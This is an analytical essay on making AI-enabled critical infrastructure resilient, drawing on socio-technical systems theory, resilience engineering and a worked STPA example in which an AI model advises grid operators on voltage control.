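# Technical Architecture, Governance and Human Factors in the Resilience of AI-Enabled Critical Infrastructure

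## What is being combined, and what resilience means

Critical infrastructure is the equipment and networks that provide services a society cannot go without for long, such as electricity, drinking water, transport, hospitals and payments. Operators have used computers to run it for decades and have recently begun to add artificial intelligence, mostly machine-learning models that predict demand, detect failing equipment or suggest what control-room staff should do next. These components can fail in ways that older automation did not, and they can fail when they are most needed. The consequences depend on how engineers built the surrounding system, who has the authority to switch the component off, and whether the people on shift can manage without it. Whether an operator should handle these three things as one problem depends on what combining them means and on what resilience means, and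 both need clarifying.

### Infrastructure and the machines that run it

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2022), the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, defines critical infrastructure as any asset, facility, equipment, network or system, or any part of one, that is necessary to provide an essential service. A service is essential if it is crucial to society's vital functions, the economy, public health and safety, or the environment. The annex covers eleven sectors: energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, public administration, space, and food. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify the critical companies and public bodies in those sectors.

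This definition is based on the service rather than the object that provides it. An earlier law, from 2008, covered only energy and transport and concentrated on protecting individual assets. A 2019 evaluation concluded that this was no longer enough for such interdependent networks. Under the newer definition, a forecasting model arguably becomes critical infrastructure once a utility can no longer supply power without it, and nobody may notice when that happens.

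Much of this infrastructure runs on operational technology (OT). *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), written for the US standards institute NIST, defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. Examples include industrial controllers, transport systems and electronic door locks. Unlike the failure of an office email server, an OT failure can have direct physical effects. If a pump controller fails, for example, a tank can overflow or a town can lose water pressure.

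### Where AI sits, level by level

Engineers commonly describe an OT network with the Purdue model, which arranges devices in levels from the physical process up to the company's offices. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, lists typical AI uses for each level. Following one measurement up through the levels, such as the oil temperature in a large grid transformer, shows how the model works.

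Level 0 consists of field devices, such as sensors, valves and switches. For example, a probe in the transformer reads the temperature. The main role of these devices in AI is to supply data that engineers use to train models or identify significant deviations.

Level 1 holds the local controllers, small rugged computers that each regulate one piece of equipment. The transformer's controller starts the cooling fans when the oil passes a set temperature. Some newer controllers also run lightweight, pretrained predictive models that flag odd readings, balance loads or help keep the equipment in a known safe state.

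Human operators become involved at Level 2, where supervisory systems gather readings from many controllers and display them on a screen. The best known type is SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). Predictive models at this level monitor for early signs of equipment trouble and raise an alert.

Level 3 covers a whole site or region. It includes the historian, a database of past measurements. A model can use months of recorded oil temperatures to estimate when the transformer will need maintenance. Other models at this level produce recommendations for operators.

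Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, where large language models and AI agents are mostly found. They streamline office work or combine OT and IT data to detect an intruder.

Predictive machine learning dominates from Level 0 to Level 3, and language models are used above that, often on data the company has exported from the OT network. In practice, the levels differ in how much time a person has to catch a mistake. A bad maintenance plan at Level 4 may sit in a queue for a week before anyone acts on it, while a bad command at Level 1 can move equipment immediately.

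The levels of the stack are also becoming less clearly separated. CISA notes that some OT devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. Such a device can link Level 1 directly to its supplier's cloud, bypassing every level in between. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* describes operators using AI for real-time load management and, recently, tools in which several AI agents together support a decision. An operator who knows only a model's level therefore knows less than before about what that model can affect.

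### How far adoption has gone

Reliable figures for the share of operators that use AI are hard to find, so the evidence comes from trade reporting and regulators, and it is clearest for electricity. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) names demand forecasting and deciding which maintenance to do first as current uses. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) lists facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service. Most of these uses are advisory or office work in the upper half of the Purdue model, where the AI's output still passes through a person or a conventional program before it can affect a switch.

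Wilden reports that utilities are held back from going further by AI output that is uneven or impossible to audit. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. In September 2026, New York's utility regulator moved to make utilities report on their AI use twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*, reports the regulators' view that the increasing use of AI creates new risks for critical infrastructure. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, argues that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are monitoring their OT. Lee runs Dragos, an OT security company, and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion,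 but the utilities' difficulty with audits is consistent with it.

The broadest statement of the problem is *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), published on 3 December by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. *Load-Bearing* argues that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. It compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, which exposed them to many cyber threats they still struggle with. It also says that infrastructure sectors increasingly rely on AI for their core operations. This seems fair if core operations include the demand forecast a utility uses to plan the next day's schedule, since a bad forecast can leave a grid short of power even when no model controls the equipment. The trade reporting does not support the stronger claim that models are opening and closing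 circuit breakers.

Pendleton and colleagues also stress that AI and infrastructure depend on each other. AI helps to manage the grid, transport and communications, and it needs data centres, power, water and telecommunications to run. Rule-makers and lobbyists are already addressing both sides of this dependence. Utility Dive's *NERC advances AI, crypto reliability standards* (2026) describes proposed rules from the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid. The rules would apply to computing sites that draw 50 megawatts or more, roughly the average demand of 40,000 American homes. In mid-October, the rules still needed approval from that body's board and from federal regulators. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) covers a call by an advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, for the US government to designate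 the AI sector itself as critical infrastructure. The group argues that one attack could cascade across several industries. The European Union already lists cloud and data-centre providers under digital infrastructure.

The loop causes the most difficulty during a recovery. Suppose a storm blacks out a region that includes the data centre hosting the grid operator's forecasting model. Backup generators keep the data centre running for a while, but if they run out of fuel, or if the telephone and data lines fail first, the operator has to restart the grid without a tool it normally uses every day. Staff can manage this if they still know how. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gradually displace human labour, which would leave fewer chances for a person to step in or reverse course.

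### Three strands in one control room

The storm case involves equipment, authority and skill. Each is one part of the proposed combination and needs a definition. The following hypothetical control room illustrates all three. At three in the morning at an electricity transmission company, an AI model is forecasting the load on each line for the next hour and recommending which lines to switch in or out.

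Technical architecture is how hardware, software, AI models, data links and safeguards are arranged and connected. In this room, one architectural choice is whether each recommendation has to pass through a separate program that rejects any switching that would overload a line. Where that program gets its measurements matters just as much. If it reads the same sensor feed as the model, a single bad feed can cause errors in both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly separate safeguards at once.

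Governance means the rules, decision rights, incentives and accountability under which an organisation buys, runs and changes a system, including the rules that regulators and contracts impose. If the shift supervisor thinks the forecasts have started to look strange, governance determines whether the supervisor may turn the model off alone or must call a manager first, and who answers for the cost if the forecasts were fine.

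Human factors are what people can perceive, decide and do in a given job, and how design, training and staffing affect this. For example, a control-room operator may have forty alarms on the screen and ninety seconds to accept or refuse an AI model's recommendation, and may not have run the desk without the model for eleven months. Rules and wiring diagrams don't show whether that operator can do what the plan requires.

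Real decisions usually involve more than one of technical architecture, governance and human factors. For example, CISA wants operators to be able to switch the AI off. Engineers have to build the off switch and a fallback, either conventional automation or manual operation, that takes over from the AI. Managers have to authorize someone on the night shift to use the switch, and trainers have to make sure the shift can then run the grid with the fallback. It is disputed whether these people need to work together or only to do their own jobs well.

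### Four meanings of resilience

People on both sides of that dispute appeal to resilience, often without meaning the same thing. David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University and one of the founders of the field called resilience engineering, sorted the technical uses of the word into four groups. In the scheme of Woods (2015), resilience can mean:

- rebound, the return to normal after a shock;
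- robustness, the ability to absorb a wider range of disturbances and carry on as intended;
- graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch when a surprise pushes the system past the limits of what it can normally handle;
- sustained adaptability, the ability to go on adapting to new surprises over long periods as conditions change.

Graceful extensibility, the least familiar of these, is a system's ability to adapt when events push it beyond its boundaries. Its opposite is brittleness, which Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, describes as a rapid fall-off or collapse of performance beyond those boundaries. One of Woods's examples is a hospital emergency department after a mass-casualty event, when staff cannot treat patients in the usual way and so bring in other people, change who does what and reorder their priorities. Robustness, by contrast,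 concerns the disturbances that a system can handle within its boundaries.

A system can have one of these and lack another. For example, a town might have three water pumps, each able to deliver 100 litres a second, and a normal peak demand of 190. Any two pumps can meet that demand, so the system is robust to the failure of one. Then a wildfire reaches the edge of town during a heatwave, fire crews open the hydrants, and demand climbs to 340, but the three pumps together can deliver only 300. Pressure drops, the overloaded motors shut down automatically to prevent damage, and a shortfall of about 12 percent becomes a total loss of water. Engineers restart the pumps within four hours, which is a good rebound. But the system was brittle, because demand beyond its capacity shut it down and left the fire crews without water while they needed it.

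The next town is less robust. It has the same demand but only two pumps, so a single breakdown leaves some streets dry. In the same fire, though, its operators telephone the factory and the car washes to ask them to stop drawing water. They also close off some districts in turn and open a link to a neighbouring network, so the hydrants and the hospital stay supplied. Ten years later those operators have retired, the telephone list is out of date, and an AI scheduler saves energy by running the pumps close to their limits. On ordinary days the service is better than it was. But the town could stretch to meet the first fire and probably could not do so for a second, so it lacked sustained adaptability.

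Woods regards this kind of loss as a constant danger, because managers under pressure to produce can easily mistake the people who could stretch the system for slack. The statement "AI makes the grid more resilient" is therefore incomplete. A model that predicts transformer failures probably adds robustness, but the same project may add or remove graceful extensibility, depending on what happens to the staff and their practice.

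European Union law defines a critical entity's resilience through eight verbs for dealing with an incident, which include "prevent", "resist", "absorb", "accommodate" and "recover". Most of the eight describe robustness or rebound, although "accommodate" could also cover some stretching, so the legal definition does not settle what resilience means either. For AI in infrastructure, a better working definition is the capacity to keep an essential service going, or to restore it, under disturbance, including disturbance that nobody planned for. Because this definition includes unplanned disturbance, passing every test its engineers thought to set is not enough to make the first town resilient.

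### Three versions of the claim

"Handle the three strands as one" can refer to at least three different proposals, which would require very different things of the company in the control-room example.

The weak version requires every strand to get attention. The company meets it if its engineers build a sound fallback, its lawyers and managers write clear rules about who may switch the model off, and its trainers run regular exercises, even if the three groups never meet. The company fails if it neglects a strand, for instance by buying the model and the backup servers and leaving the night shift to work out the rest.

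The moderate version adds that each strand's decisions must rest on a shared analysis of all three. The groups keep their own budgets, managers and professional standards, but they work from one account of how the system can fail and what each group relies on the others to do. Suppose the trainers find that one operator can properly check twelve recommendations an hour. Under the moderate version, they must share that figure with the engineers, who may have designed the model to issue thirty an hour, and with the managers, who may have written a rule that a human approves every one. Under the weak version, all three groups could work carefully and still require the operator to approve more recommendations than one person can properly check.

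In the strong version, the company runs one process with one owner, a person or office that decides on the design, the rules and the staffing together, weighs trade-offs among them, and is accountable for the result. If twelve checks an hour are too few, the owner can slow the model down, hire a second operator or drop the approval rule without negotiating among departments. But the owner also has authority over the people whose job is to object. For that reason, a company could accept the moderate version and reject the strong one. It would then share the analysis with a separate safety team that keeps its own reporting line and the power to say no.

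## Joint optimisation: why people and technology were first designed together

An operator who can check twelve recommendations an hour is badly matched with a model that issues thirty, even if each performs well alone. British researchers studied similar mismatches in coal mines in the 1940s and 1950s and based a theory on them. They called a workplace a socio-technical system, meaning that people, organisation and technology produce a result together and nobody can fully understand any of the three separately. Most later arguments for designing them together draw on this work.

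### How the longwall broke up the crews

Before mechanisation, small crews of British miners dug coal by hand. Each crew was responsible for the whole job and largely ran itself. Electric cutters and a conveyor belt then made it possible to work one long coal face, a method miners called longwall. Managers split the work into single tasks, gave each man one and spread the tasks over three shifts. Men who depended on one another's workmanship now seldom met, and supervisors had to do the coordinating that the crews had once done themselves.

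Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls that productivity did not keep pace with mechanisation, that absence averaged 20 percent and that men were leaving the mines for factories. In *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting* (1951), Eric Trist, a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a trainee there who had been a miner, linked the miners' troubles to the way the new method divided the work. *Sociotechnical Systems*, a summary by the management podcast Talking About Organizations, notes that mechanisation destroyed the social ties of the people it was meant to help.

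The article left out the most hopeful evidence. At Bamforth's old colliery, miners in a seam called the Haighmoor had returned to the older way of working while using newer equipment. Groups swapped roles and shifts among themselves and needed little supervision. According to Trist, the regional coal board stopped the research and objected to any mention of the seam in print. It wanted tighter managerial control and feared that other miners would expect the same freedom.

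### Two coal faces compared

Trist, Higgin and colleagues later made a measured comparison of two longwall faces at neighbouring pits in the Durham coalfield, reported in *Alternative Work Organizations*, a revision of two chapters from their 1963 book. Both faces were in the same seam and had the same cutting technology and set of jobs. On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with one task and its own pay sheet. On the composite face, 41 men formed one group, shared one pay sheet equally and rotated tasks and shifts under a scheme of their own.

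| Measure | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Output per man per shift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 67–78% | 95% |
| Production cycles running late after the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Shifts missed, all reasons | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Shifts missed, no reason given | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Weeks worked before failing to complete a cut | 12 | 65 |

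The composite face's raw output was about 50 percent higher than the conventional face's. But its coal was thicker, and the conventional face had worse haulage, so Trist and colleagues measured each face against its own potential. On that basis the composite face did between 20 and 40 percent better, depending on how much of the haulage trouble was due to the conventional organisation itself. In 1981 Trist put the advantage at 25 percent, near the low end of that range, but he described the two faces as alike in everything except work organisation, which was less careful than the original study's treatment of the differences in coal and haulage.

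Men on the conventional face spent 32 percent of their working time on tasks outside the production cycle. Only 7 of those percentage points were unavoidable, and the other 25 were work that one group made for another. Cutters were paid by the yard and left coal behind for the fillers to dig out. Fillers were paid by the ton and set roof supports with little thought for the men who had to move the conveyor next. Nobody had much reason to stop this because the mine also paid for the extra work.

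One face of each kind is a small sample. Trist and colleagues say the better conventional faces probably outperformed the weaker composite ones, and they claim to have established the direction of the effect but perhaps not its size. The result also calls for caution because the composite men had chosen their own team-mates and 42 percent of their possible earnings depended on output. The composite face changed both governance (pay and the right to allocate jobs) and human factors (skills and rotation), so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

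A second, more closely matched comparison covered two composite faces side by side in one pit, with the same technology, pay agreement and level of experience. On one face the men mostly kept to a single task and place, while on the other they rotated freely. The rotating team's output was only 2 to 3 percent higher. The teams differed more when the coal thinned and each man had more to move in less time. One-day absences doubled on the first face and hardly changed on the second. The rotating team spread the extra load, put its most experienced men on the critical jobs and allowed up to three shifts to recover from a delay, whereas the other team insisted on recovering within one. This part of the mining evidence bears most directly on resilience, although it comes from only two teams.

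### What joint optimisation claims

The Tavistock researchers first spoke of finding the best match between the social and the technical. In the 1960s their Australian colleague Fred Emery restated this as joint optimisation. As Trist reports the argument, technology obeys the laws of natural science, while workers have purposes of their own, and neither can produce anything without the other. Optimising only one therefore produces a worse whole than choosing both together.

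A small example shows when this is true. Suppose a grid control room can use either a fast model that issues thirty recommendations an hour or a slow one that issues twelve, each with alternatives and reasons. It can staff the desk with one operator, who accepts or refuses each recommendation, or with two, who discuss the options. The invented scores below rate, out of 100, how well each combination keeps the supply secure over a year.

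| | One operator | Crew of two |
|---|---|---|
| Fast model | 60 | 55 |
| Slow model | 50 | 80 |

The room starts with the fast model and one operator. The engineers take the staffing as given and keep the fast model, because changing it would lower performance from 60 to 50. The managers take the model as given and keep the single operator, because changing the staffing would lower performance from 60 to 55. Each group chooses correctly from the options it considers, but the room stays at 60 when changing both would raise it to 80. Trying one change at a time doesn't help, because whichever change comes first makes the service worse.

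Let V(t, w) be the performance of technical design t with work organisation w. Joint optimisation chooses the pair that maximises V. Separate optimisation chooses the best t under the present w, and the best w under the present t. If V is the sum of a technical score and a social score, f(t) + g(w), both methods find the same pair, because the best technical design is then the same under any work organisation. Separate optimisation can go wrong only if the best choice on one side depends on the choice made on the other.

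So Emery's claim is too strong as a general law. Whether the social and technical sides interact enough to matter is an empirical question for each control room. The mining comparison doesn't settle it even for mines, because it covered two work organisations with only one technology. It shows that organisation mattered a great deal at those coal faces. To show that the best technology depended on the organisation, someone would also have had to measure both organisations with a different technology.

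The table also shows how joint optimisation differs from more familiar practices, which begin after somebody has picked the cell. Usability work would improve the fast model's screen, user training would help the single operator keep up with the model, and change management would persuade the staff to accept it. All of these are worth doing and might raise the 60 to 65.

### The operator and the machine as one unit

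In *Cognitive Systems Engineering: New Wine in New Bottles* (1983), David Woods and the psychologist Erik Hollnagel applied a related idea to control rooms. Existing theories of safety could not explain why the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had been so confused during the 1979 accident. Hollnagel and Woods proposed studying a single unit, the joint cognitive system, in which people and machines notice, decide and act together.

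This changes what an investigator measures. Suppose a model flags 90 of every 100 developing faults but also raises 900 false alarms, and an operator hurrying through the alarms dismisses 45 of the 90 real faults. An investigator who tests only the model records a score of 90, while one who watches only the operator may conclude that the operator is careless. The people who depend on the grid care about the combined result, which is that the model and operator together act on 45 faults out of 100. A higher alarm threshold, a second operator or both might improve that result.

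Emery analysed the social and technical systems separately and then matched them, whereas Hollnagel and Woods start with the two combined. Their unit of analysis suits a control room well, but it is narrower than the Tavistock's and tends to leave out pay and contracts, which caused much of the damage at the conventional coal face.

### Who may change the system after delivery

Even a well-chosen pair may not stay the best one, because suppliers update models, demand changes and experienced staff leave. In *The Principles of Sociotechnical Design*, Cherns (1976) condensed the Tavistock work into a list of principles, several of which concern what happens after the designers have gone. The principle of incompletion holds that design is never finished. Designers following minimal critical specification fix only what is essential and leave the rest to the people who will do the job. Cherns also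 argues, on grounds of efficiency and reliability rather than moral ones, that those closest to the work should have control, information and discretion.

The British psychologist Chris Clegg revised and extended the list in *Sociotechnical Principles for System Design* (2000). He holds that the managers and users of a system should own it and its design, and that people should be able to control problems at their source.

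Suppose a supplier's overnight update raises the slow model's output from twelve recommendations an hour to thirty. Under these principles, the people who run the room should have a say in accepting the update and a way to reverse it. They should probably also be able to adjust how often the model interrupts them. It is much less clear that they should be able to loosen the limits in the separate program that rejects dangerous switching, since a tired crew at three in the morning may have a good local reason to do so and still be wrong. One sensible division, which the principles allow but do not specify, would let the crew restrict or withdraw the model on their own authority but require someone else's agreement to weaken a safeguard.

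### A current version for power, rail and air traffic

AI4REALNET, a research project funded by the European Union and Switzerland, applies socio-technical design to AI in control rooms. Its partners include the grid companies TenneT and RTE, and the Swiss Federal Railways. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) sets out the project's design for power grids, railways and air traffic management.

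The framework divides the work into eight functions. When a power line approaches its limit, for example, the system determines the context from live data and a simulator, and anticipates the overload. It selects a mode of interaction suited to the situation and interacts with the operator. It verifies that possible remedies comply with the rules before assisting the operator with them, then learns from the operator's choice and any feedback. The eighth function checks the AI's behaviour throughout, so that supervisors or a regulator can respond to anomalies.

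Joint optimisation most clearly influences the form of the AI's advice. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions, which they call the first AI decision-support tool deployed in a transmission operator's control room. It gives evidence for and against a range of options, whereas a more conventional tool would give one recommendation to accept or refuse. This uses the operator's expertise and reduces the risk of trusting the tool too much or too little. The framework also makes operators' learning a design goal. For example, the AI can show operators patterns in their own decisions so that they notice their biases, which may help counter the loss of skill that automation can cause.

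These eight functions cover governance mainly as compliance and monitoring. None of them specifies how many people are on shift or who may accept a new version of the model, and the Tavistock evidence suggests that these choices can matter as much as the interface. The project's power-grid case study illustrates the framework in use, but finding out whether joint design gives better results than designing the parts separately would require comparing the two.

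### How well the theory stands up

Controlled comparisons are also few in the older literature, and Trist acknowledges that successful experiments rarely spread. In the East Midlands coalfield, self-managing groups had unusually high productivity until a regional agreement gave special pay to operators of the new machines. The special pay split the groups, a new chairman ended the research, and conventional working returned within a year or two. At a textile mill in Ahmedabad, India, the automatic loom sheds kept their group system, but the other sheds gradually returned to their old way of working after training lapsed and new middle managers arrived. Norwegian field experiments of the 1960s mostly did not spread beyond their sites, although Swedish firms later took up the approach.

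Trist argues that firms kept dropping a successful approach because it threatened people's power, and at one point also suggests unconscious envy of the innovators. Envy is hard to accept as an explanation because it could excuse any failure. The threat to power is more persuasive, since the coal board did not dispute the Durham results and simply had other priorities. If this is right, the experiments often failed because of governance outside the work group, which the design had not covered. However, Allsop and Wray, in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, found that British miners' group autonomy outlasted repeated changes in pay and technology, and ended only when full automation brought surveillance with it.

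Critics also often complain that the theory is vague. Walker (2008), in *A Review of Sociotechnical Systems Theory*, warns that the meaning of "sociotechnical" is often unclear and that the term could become a buzzword. *What To Do When You Can't Have It All* made the theory testable by specifying a set of dependencies between social and technical features, which significantly distinguished higher-performing manufacturers from lower-performing ones. More than 50 American industrial sites have used software based on it. The correlation among manufacturers, however, cannot show that joint design caused the better performance.

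For infrastructure, the theory's narrow focus on the workplace is a bigger problem. Trist extended it from the work group to whole organisations and then to industries and societies, so regulators have a place in it, but its detailed methods are mostly for work groups. Only later theories of hierarchical control traced commands and feedback from the regulator down to the device. Attackers are even harder to fit into the theory. A miner who could do every job on the coal face made the crew more adaptable, and impersonation was not a concern. In a control room, giving an operator equally broad permissions means that an intruder who steals the operator's login can do more harm. Researchers have since applied socio-technical methods to cyber security, but the coal-face evidence doesn't show how much discretion is safe when someone may be abusing it.

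## Safety as control: one diagram from regulator to device

Jens Rasmussen's group at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory began by designing control and safety systems for hazardous plants. Accident records then led them to study operators and their displays, then the people who planned the operators' work, then managers, and finally the law. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) concedes that after several decades the resulting models helped individual decision-makers but were of little use for analysing the whole system. People kept adapting to local improvements in ways nobody had predicted. He concluded that researchers should start from the whole system and treat safety as a control problem.

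### Levels, and the drift of work

Rasmussen's diagram puts government at the top, followed by regulators and industry associations, the company, its management, its staff, the work itself and, at the bottom, the hazardous physical process. Laws, rules, policies and plans pass down, and each level interprets what it receives to suit local conditions. Incident reports, reviews and logs pass back up. Lawyers, economists, psychologists and engineers each study their own level, so few people study how a decision at one level affects another.

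The levels also change at different speeds. Technology changes fastest, management more slowly and legislation slowest. Rasmussen says American regulators typically take six to ten years to write detailed rules. An AI supplier could update a model dozens of times in that period.

An AcciMap charts one accident across these levels. In one of Rasmussen's examples, a lorry runs off a snowy road and spills oil into a drinking-water reservoir. The ruptured tank, the narrow road and the lorry's speed are near the bottom of the chart. The company's delivery schedule, the road-maintenance budget, the rules for tank design and national transport policy are higher up. The people who made these decisions were busy with their own work, and none was well placed to see how the decisions would combine.

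Rasmussen's explanation of why such combinations build up is probably the most influential part of the work. Three boundaries limit what people can do at work. Beyond the first the company goes bankrupt, beyond the second the workload becomes unbearable, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe. Managers push staff to keep the company away from bankruptcy, and staff look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary, until an ordinary variation carries it across.

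Backup safeguards can hide this drift, because when one lapses and the others hold, nothing happens and nobody notices. Each department's safety margin then depends on which safeguards other departments have let lapse. Rasmussen finds this pattern in the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, where separate groups had made decisions about the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, docking and timetable. The AI scheduler that saved energy by running a town's pumps close to their limits would be a small case of the same drift.

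Wider safety margins may not help for long because people tend to use them up, and safety campaigns work only while somebody keeps up the pressure. Rasmussen prefers to make the boundary visible and let people practise coping near it. For the pump operators, that could mean a display of spare capacity, along with regular exercises at high demand.

Rasmussen also expects the separate safety organisation to become obsolete, because safety becomes one criterion among several in everyday decisions when regulators set goals and leave the details to companies. This claim is more doubtful. It is close to the strong version of integration, in which one owner is responsible for everything, and it fits poorly with the theory of drift, since the line managers who would take over the safety role are under the most pressure to cut costs. A separate team might be better placed to notice where that pressure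 was leading.

### Accidents without a broken part

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed the control view into a general theory of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Some accidents involve no failed component, but older safety methods mostly look for failures and the chains of events that follow from them. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. These very sensitive sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected the false signals, but the software's requirements didn't mention them, and the software shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface.

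In STAMP, accidents happen when a system's controls fail to enforce its safety constraints, such as "the engines must keep running until the craft has landed". A controller can be a program, a person or an organisation. It sends commands to whatever it controls, receives feedback, and chooses its next command using a process model, which is its current picture of the situation. If that picture is wrong, a controller can do what its designers or managers intended and still cause an accident. STAMP gives engineers, trainers and lawyers one vocabulary for a sensor fault, a confused operator and a regulator that receives its reports too late.

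System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the method for applying this theory before an accident. Its four steps are to define the losses to prevent, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out the scenarios that could cause them.

### A worked example: AI advice on voltage

This example and its numbers are invented. A transmission company has to keep the voltage on its main lines between 380 and 420 kilovolts. When demand is low at night, lightly loaded lines push the voltage up. Operators can lower it by connecting a reactor, a large coil at a substation, or by telling power stations to hold their voltage lower. At 435 kilovolts, power stations disconnect automatically to protect themselves. A station that disconnects may have been helping to hold the voltage down, so its loss can raise the voltage further and cause others to disconnect, as happened in the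 Iberian blackout of April 2025. An AI component forecasts the voltage at each substation and advises the operator what to switch.

**Losses and hazards.** The company wants to prevent loss of supply, damage to equipment and injury. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. The main hazard here is that the voltage at some substation leaves the permitted band. Bad advice from the AI is a possible cause of that hazard, but Leveson and Thomas warn against listing causes at this point because analysts may then overlook others. Inverting the hazard gives the first constraint, that voltage must stay within the band. The second constraint is that if voltage rises above 420, someone must detect and correct this before it reaches 435.

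**The control structure.** The analysts then draw who controls what, with authority running downwards and feedback upwards. In words, the drawing looks like this:

| Controller | Sends down | Receives back |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Voltage limits, reporting duties | Incident reports, twice-yearly reports on AI use |
| Company management | Staffing levels, approval of model updates, rules on withdrawing the AI | Monthly performance figures |
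| Control-room operator | Switching commands, instructions to power stations | Voltage readings, alarms, the AI's advice |
| AI component | Advice on what to switch | Voltage readings, demand forecasts |
| Substation controllers and power stations | Physical switching and voltage adjustment | Measurements from the equipment |

The AI component is hard to place in this hierarchy. It has no authority over the operator, who can refuse its advice or switch it off, so its advice is, strictly speaking, information. The analysts treat the advice as a control action anyway, because a busy operator may accept most of it. According to Leveson and Thomas, confusing information with control actions usually makes little difference, because a later step covers missing and misleading information.

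Drawing the control structure can expose gaps before the main analysis begins. In this diagram, the AI receives no feedback on whether the operator followed its advice. The diagram also omits the supplier that retrains the model, although the supplier has more influence than anyone else over what the operator sees, so the analysts add it beside management.

**Unsafe control actions.** Next, they consider four ways each control action could be unsafe. The table applies these to the AI's advice.

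| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The AI does not advise connecting the reactor when voltage is above 420 and rising |
| Given when it does harm | The AI advises connecting the reactor when voltage is 383 and falling |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The AI advises connecting the reactor when too little time remains to do it |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The AI keeps advising a power station to hold its voltage down after morning demand has pulled the network below 385 |

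Each entry describes the actual state of the network. Errors in the AI's estimate or the operator's understanding of that state come later in the analysis, as causes. The same four types apply at higher levels of the diagram. An operator might fail to withdraw the AI after its readings have frozen, or might withdraw it when nobody on shift can manage without it. Management might approve an update the day before a holiday weekend, when demand is lowest and voltage is hardest to hold down.

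Leveson and Thomas say these four types are provably complete, so every unsafe control action belongs to one of them. But the proof doesn't ensure that analysts will identify every circumstance in which an action is unsafe. For example, analysts who have never worked a holiday weekend may not think to consider one.

"Too late" needs a number before anyone can build to it. Suppose voltage can rise by r kilovolts a minute and the operator needs t minutes to read the advice, check it and connect the reactor. The latest voltage at which advice is still useful is

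V = 435 − r × t

If r is 1.5 and t is 6, V is 426 kilovolts. If the operator is also handling a line fault and needs ten minutes, V falls to 420, the top of the permitted band. The software engineers therefore cannot set their deadline until they know how many people will be on shift and what else those people will be doing.

**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the analysts ask why an unsafe control action might happen, such as the AI giving no advice while voltage is rising. In one scenario, the AI advises connecting a reactor, but the operator refuses because a maintenance crew is working beside it. The designers assumed that operators would follow the advice, so the AI's next forecast treats the reactor as connected. The forecast voltage returns to its permitted range, and the AI gives no further advice. The operator takes this to mean that the voltage is under control and turns to another problem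 while the actual voltage keeps rising.

Every component in this scenario works as its designers intended. The underlying mistake is assuming that an earlier command took effect, which Leveson and Thomas describe as a common flaw in control algorithms. They also tell analysts to look for correct commands that are not carried out. For example, the operator might order the reactor connected but its switch might jam, or a power station might not hold its voltage down when told to.

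From these scenarios the analysts can write constraints for each level:

- **Software:** The AI must use the measured position of every reactor switch in its forecasts. If a measurement is more than thirty seconds old, the screen must show that no valid advice is available.
- **Control room:** An alarm at 420 kilovolts must come directly from the voltage measurements and not through the AI. Operators must show in timed exercises that they can connect a reactor within six minutes without the AI's help.
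- **Management:** No shift may run with fewer people than the six-minute limit requires, and no model update may go live until someone has repeated the timing calculation.
- **Regulator:** The company must give notice before the AI takes on a new function. With twice-yearly reports alone, a supplier that updates monthly could change the model about six times before the regulator heard of it.

The six-minute figure links technical architecture, human factors and governance. If managers cut the night shift, the software deadline becomes wrong even though nobody has changed the software. The moderate version of integration requires this kind of shared analysis, which does not need a single owner. Each constraint also needs evidence that it holds in practice, which an assurance case is meant to provide.

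### The same control room under older methods

Fault tree analysis starts from one unwanted event and works down to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Here the event might be that voltage reaches 435 kilovolts because nobody connected the reactor. Suppose the AI fails to give advice in one of every 100 dangerous voltage rises, and the operator misses one in 50. If these failures are independent, they coincide in one of every 5,000 rises. But an operator who assumes the voltage is safe when the AI gives no advice might miss half of the rises in which the AI fails. The two failures would then coincide in one of every 200 rises, 25 times as often.

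A fault tree can include this dependence if the analyst knows about it. STPA makes it easier to find because the analyst has to ask what the operator will believe when the AI reports nothing. Unlike STPA, the fault tree gives the company a number it can use to decide whether a direct voltage alarm is worth the cost.

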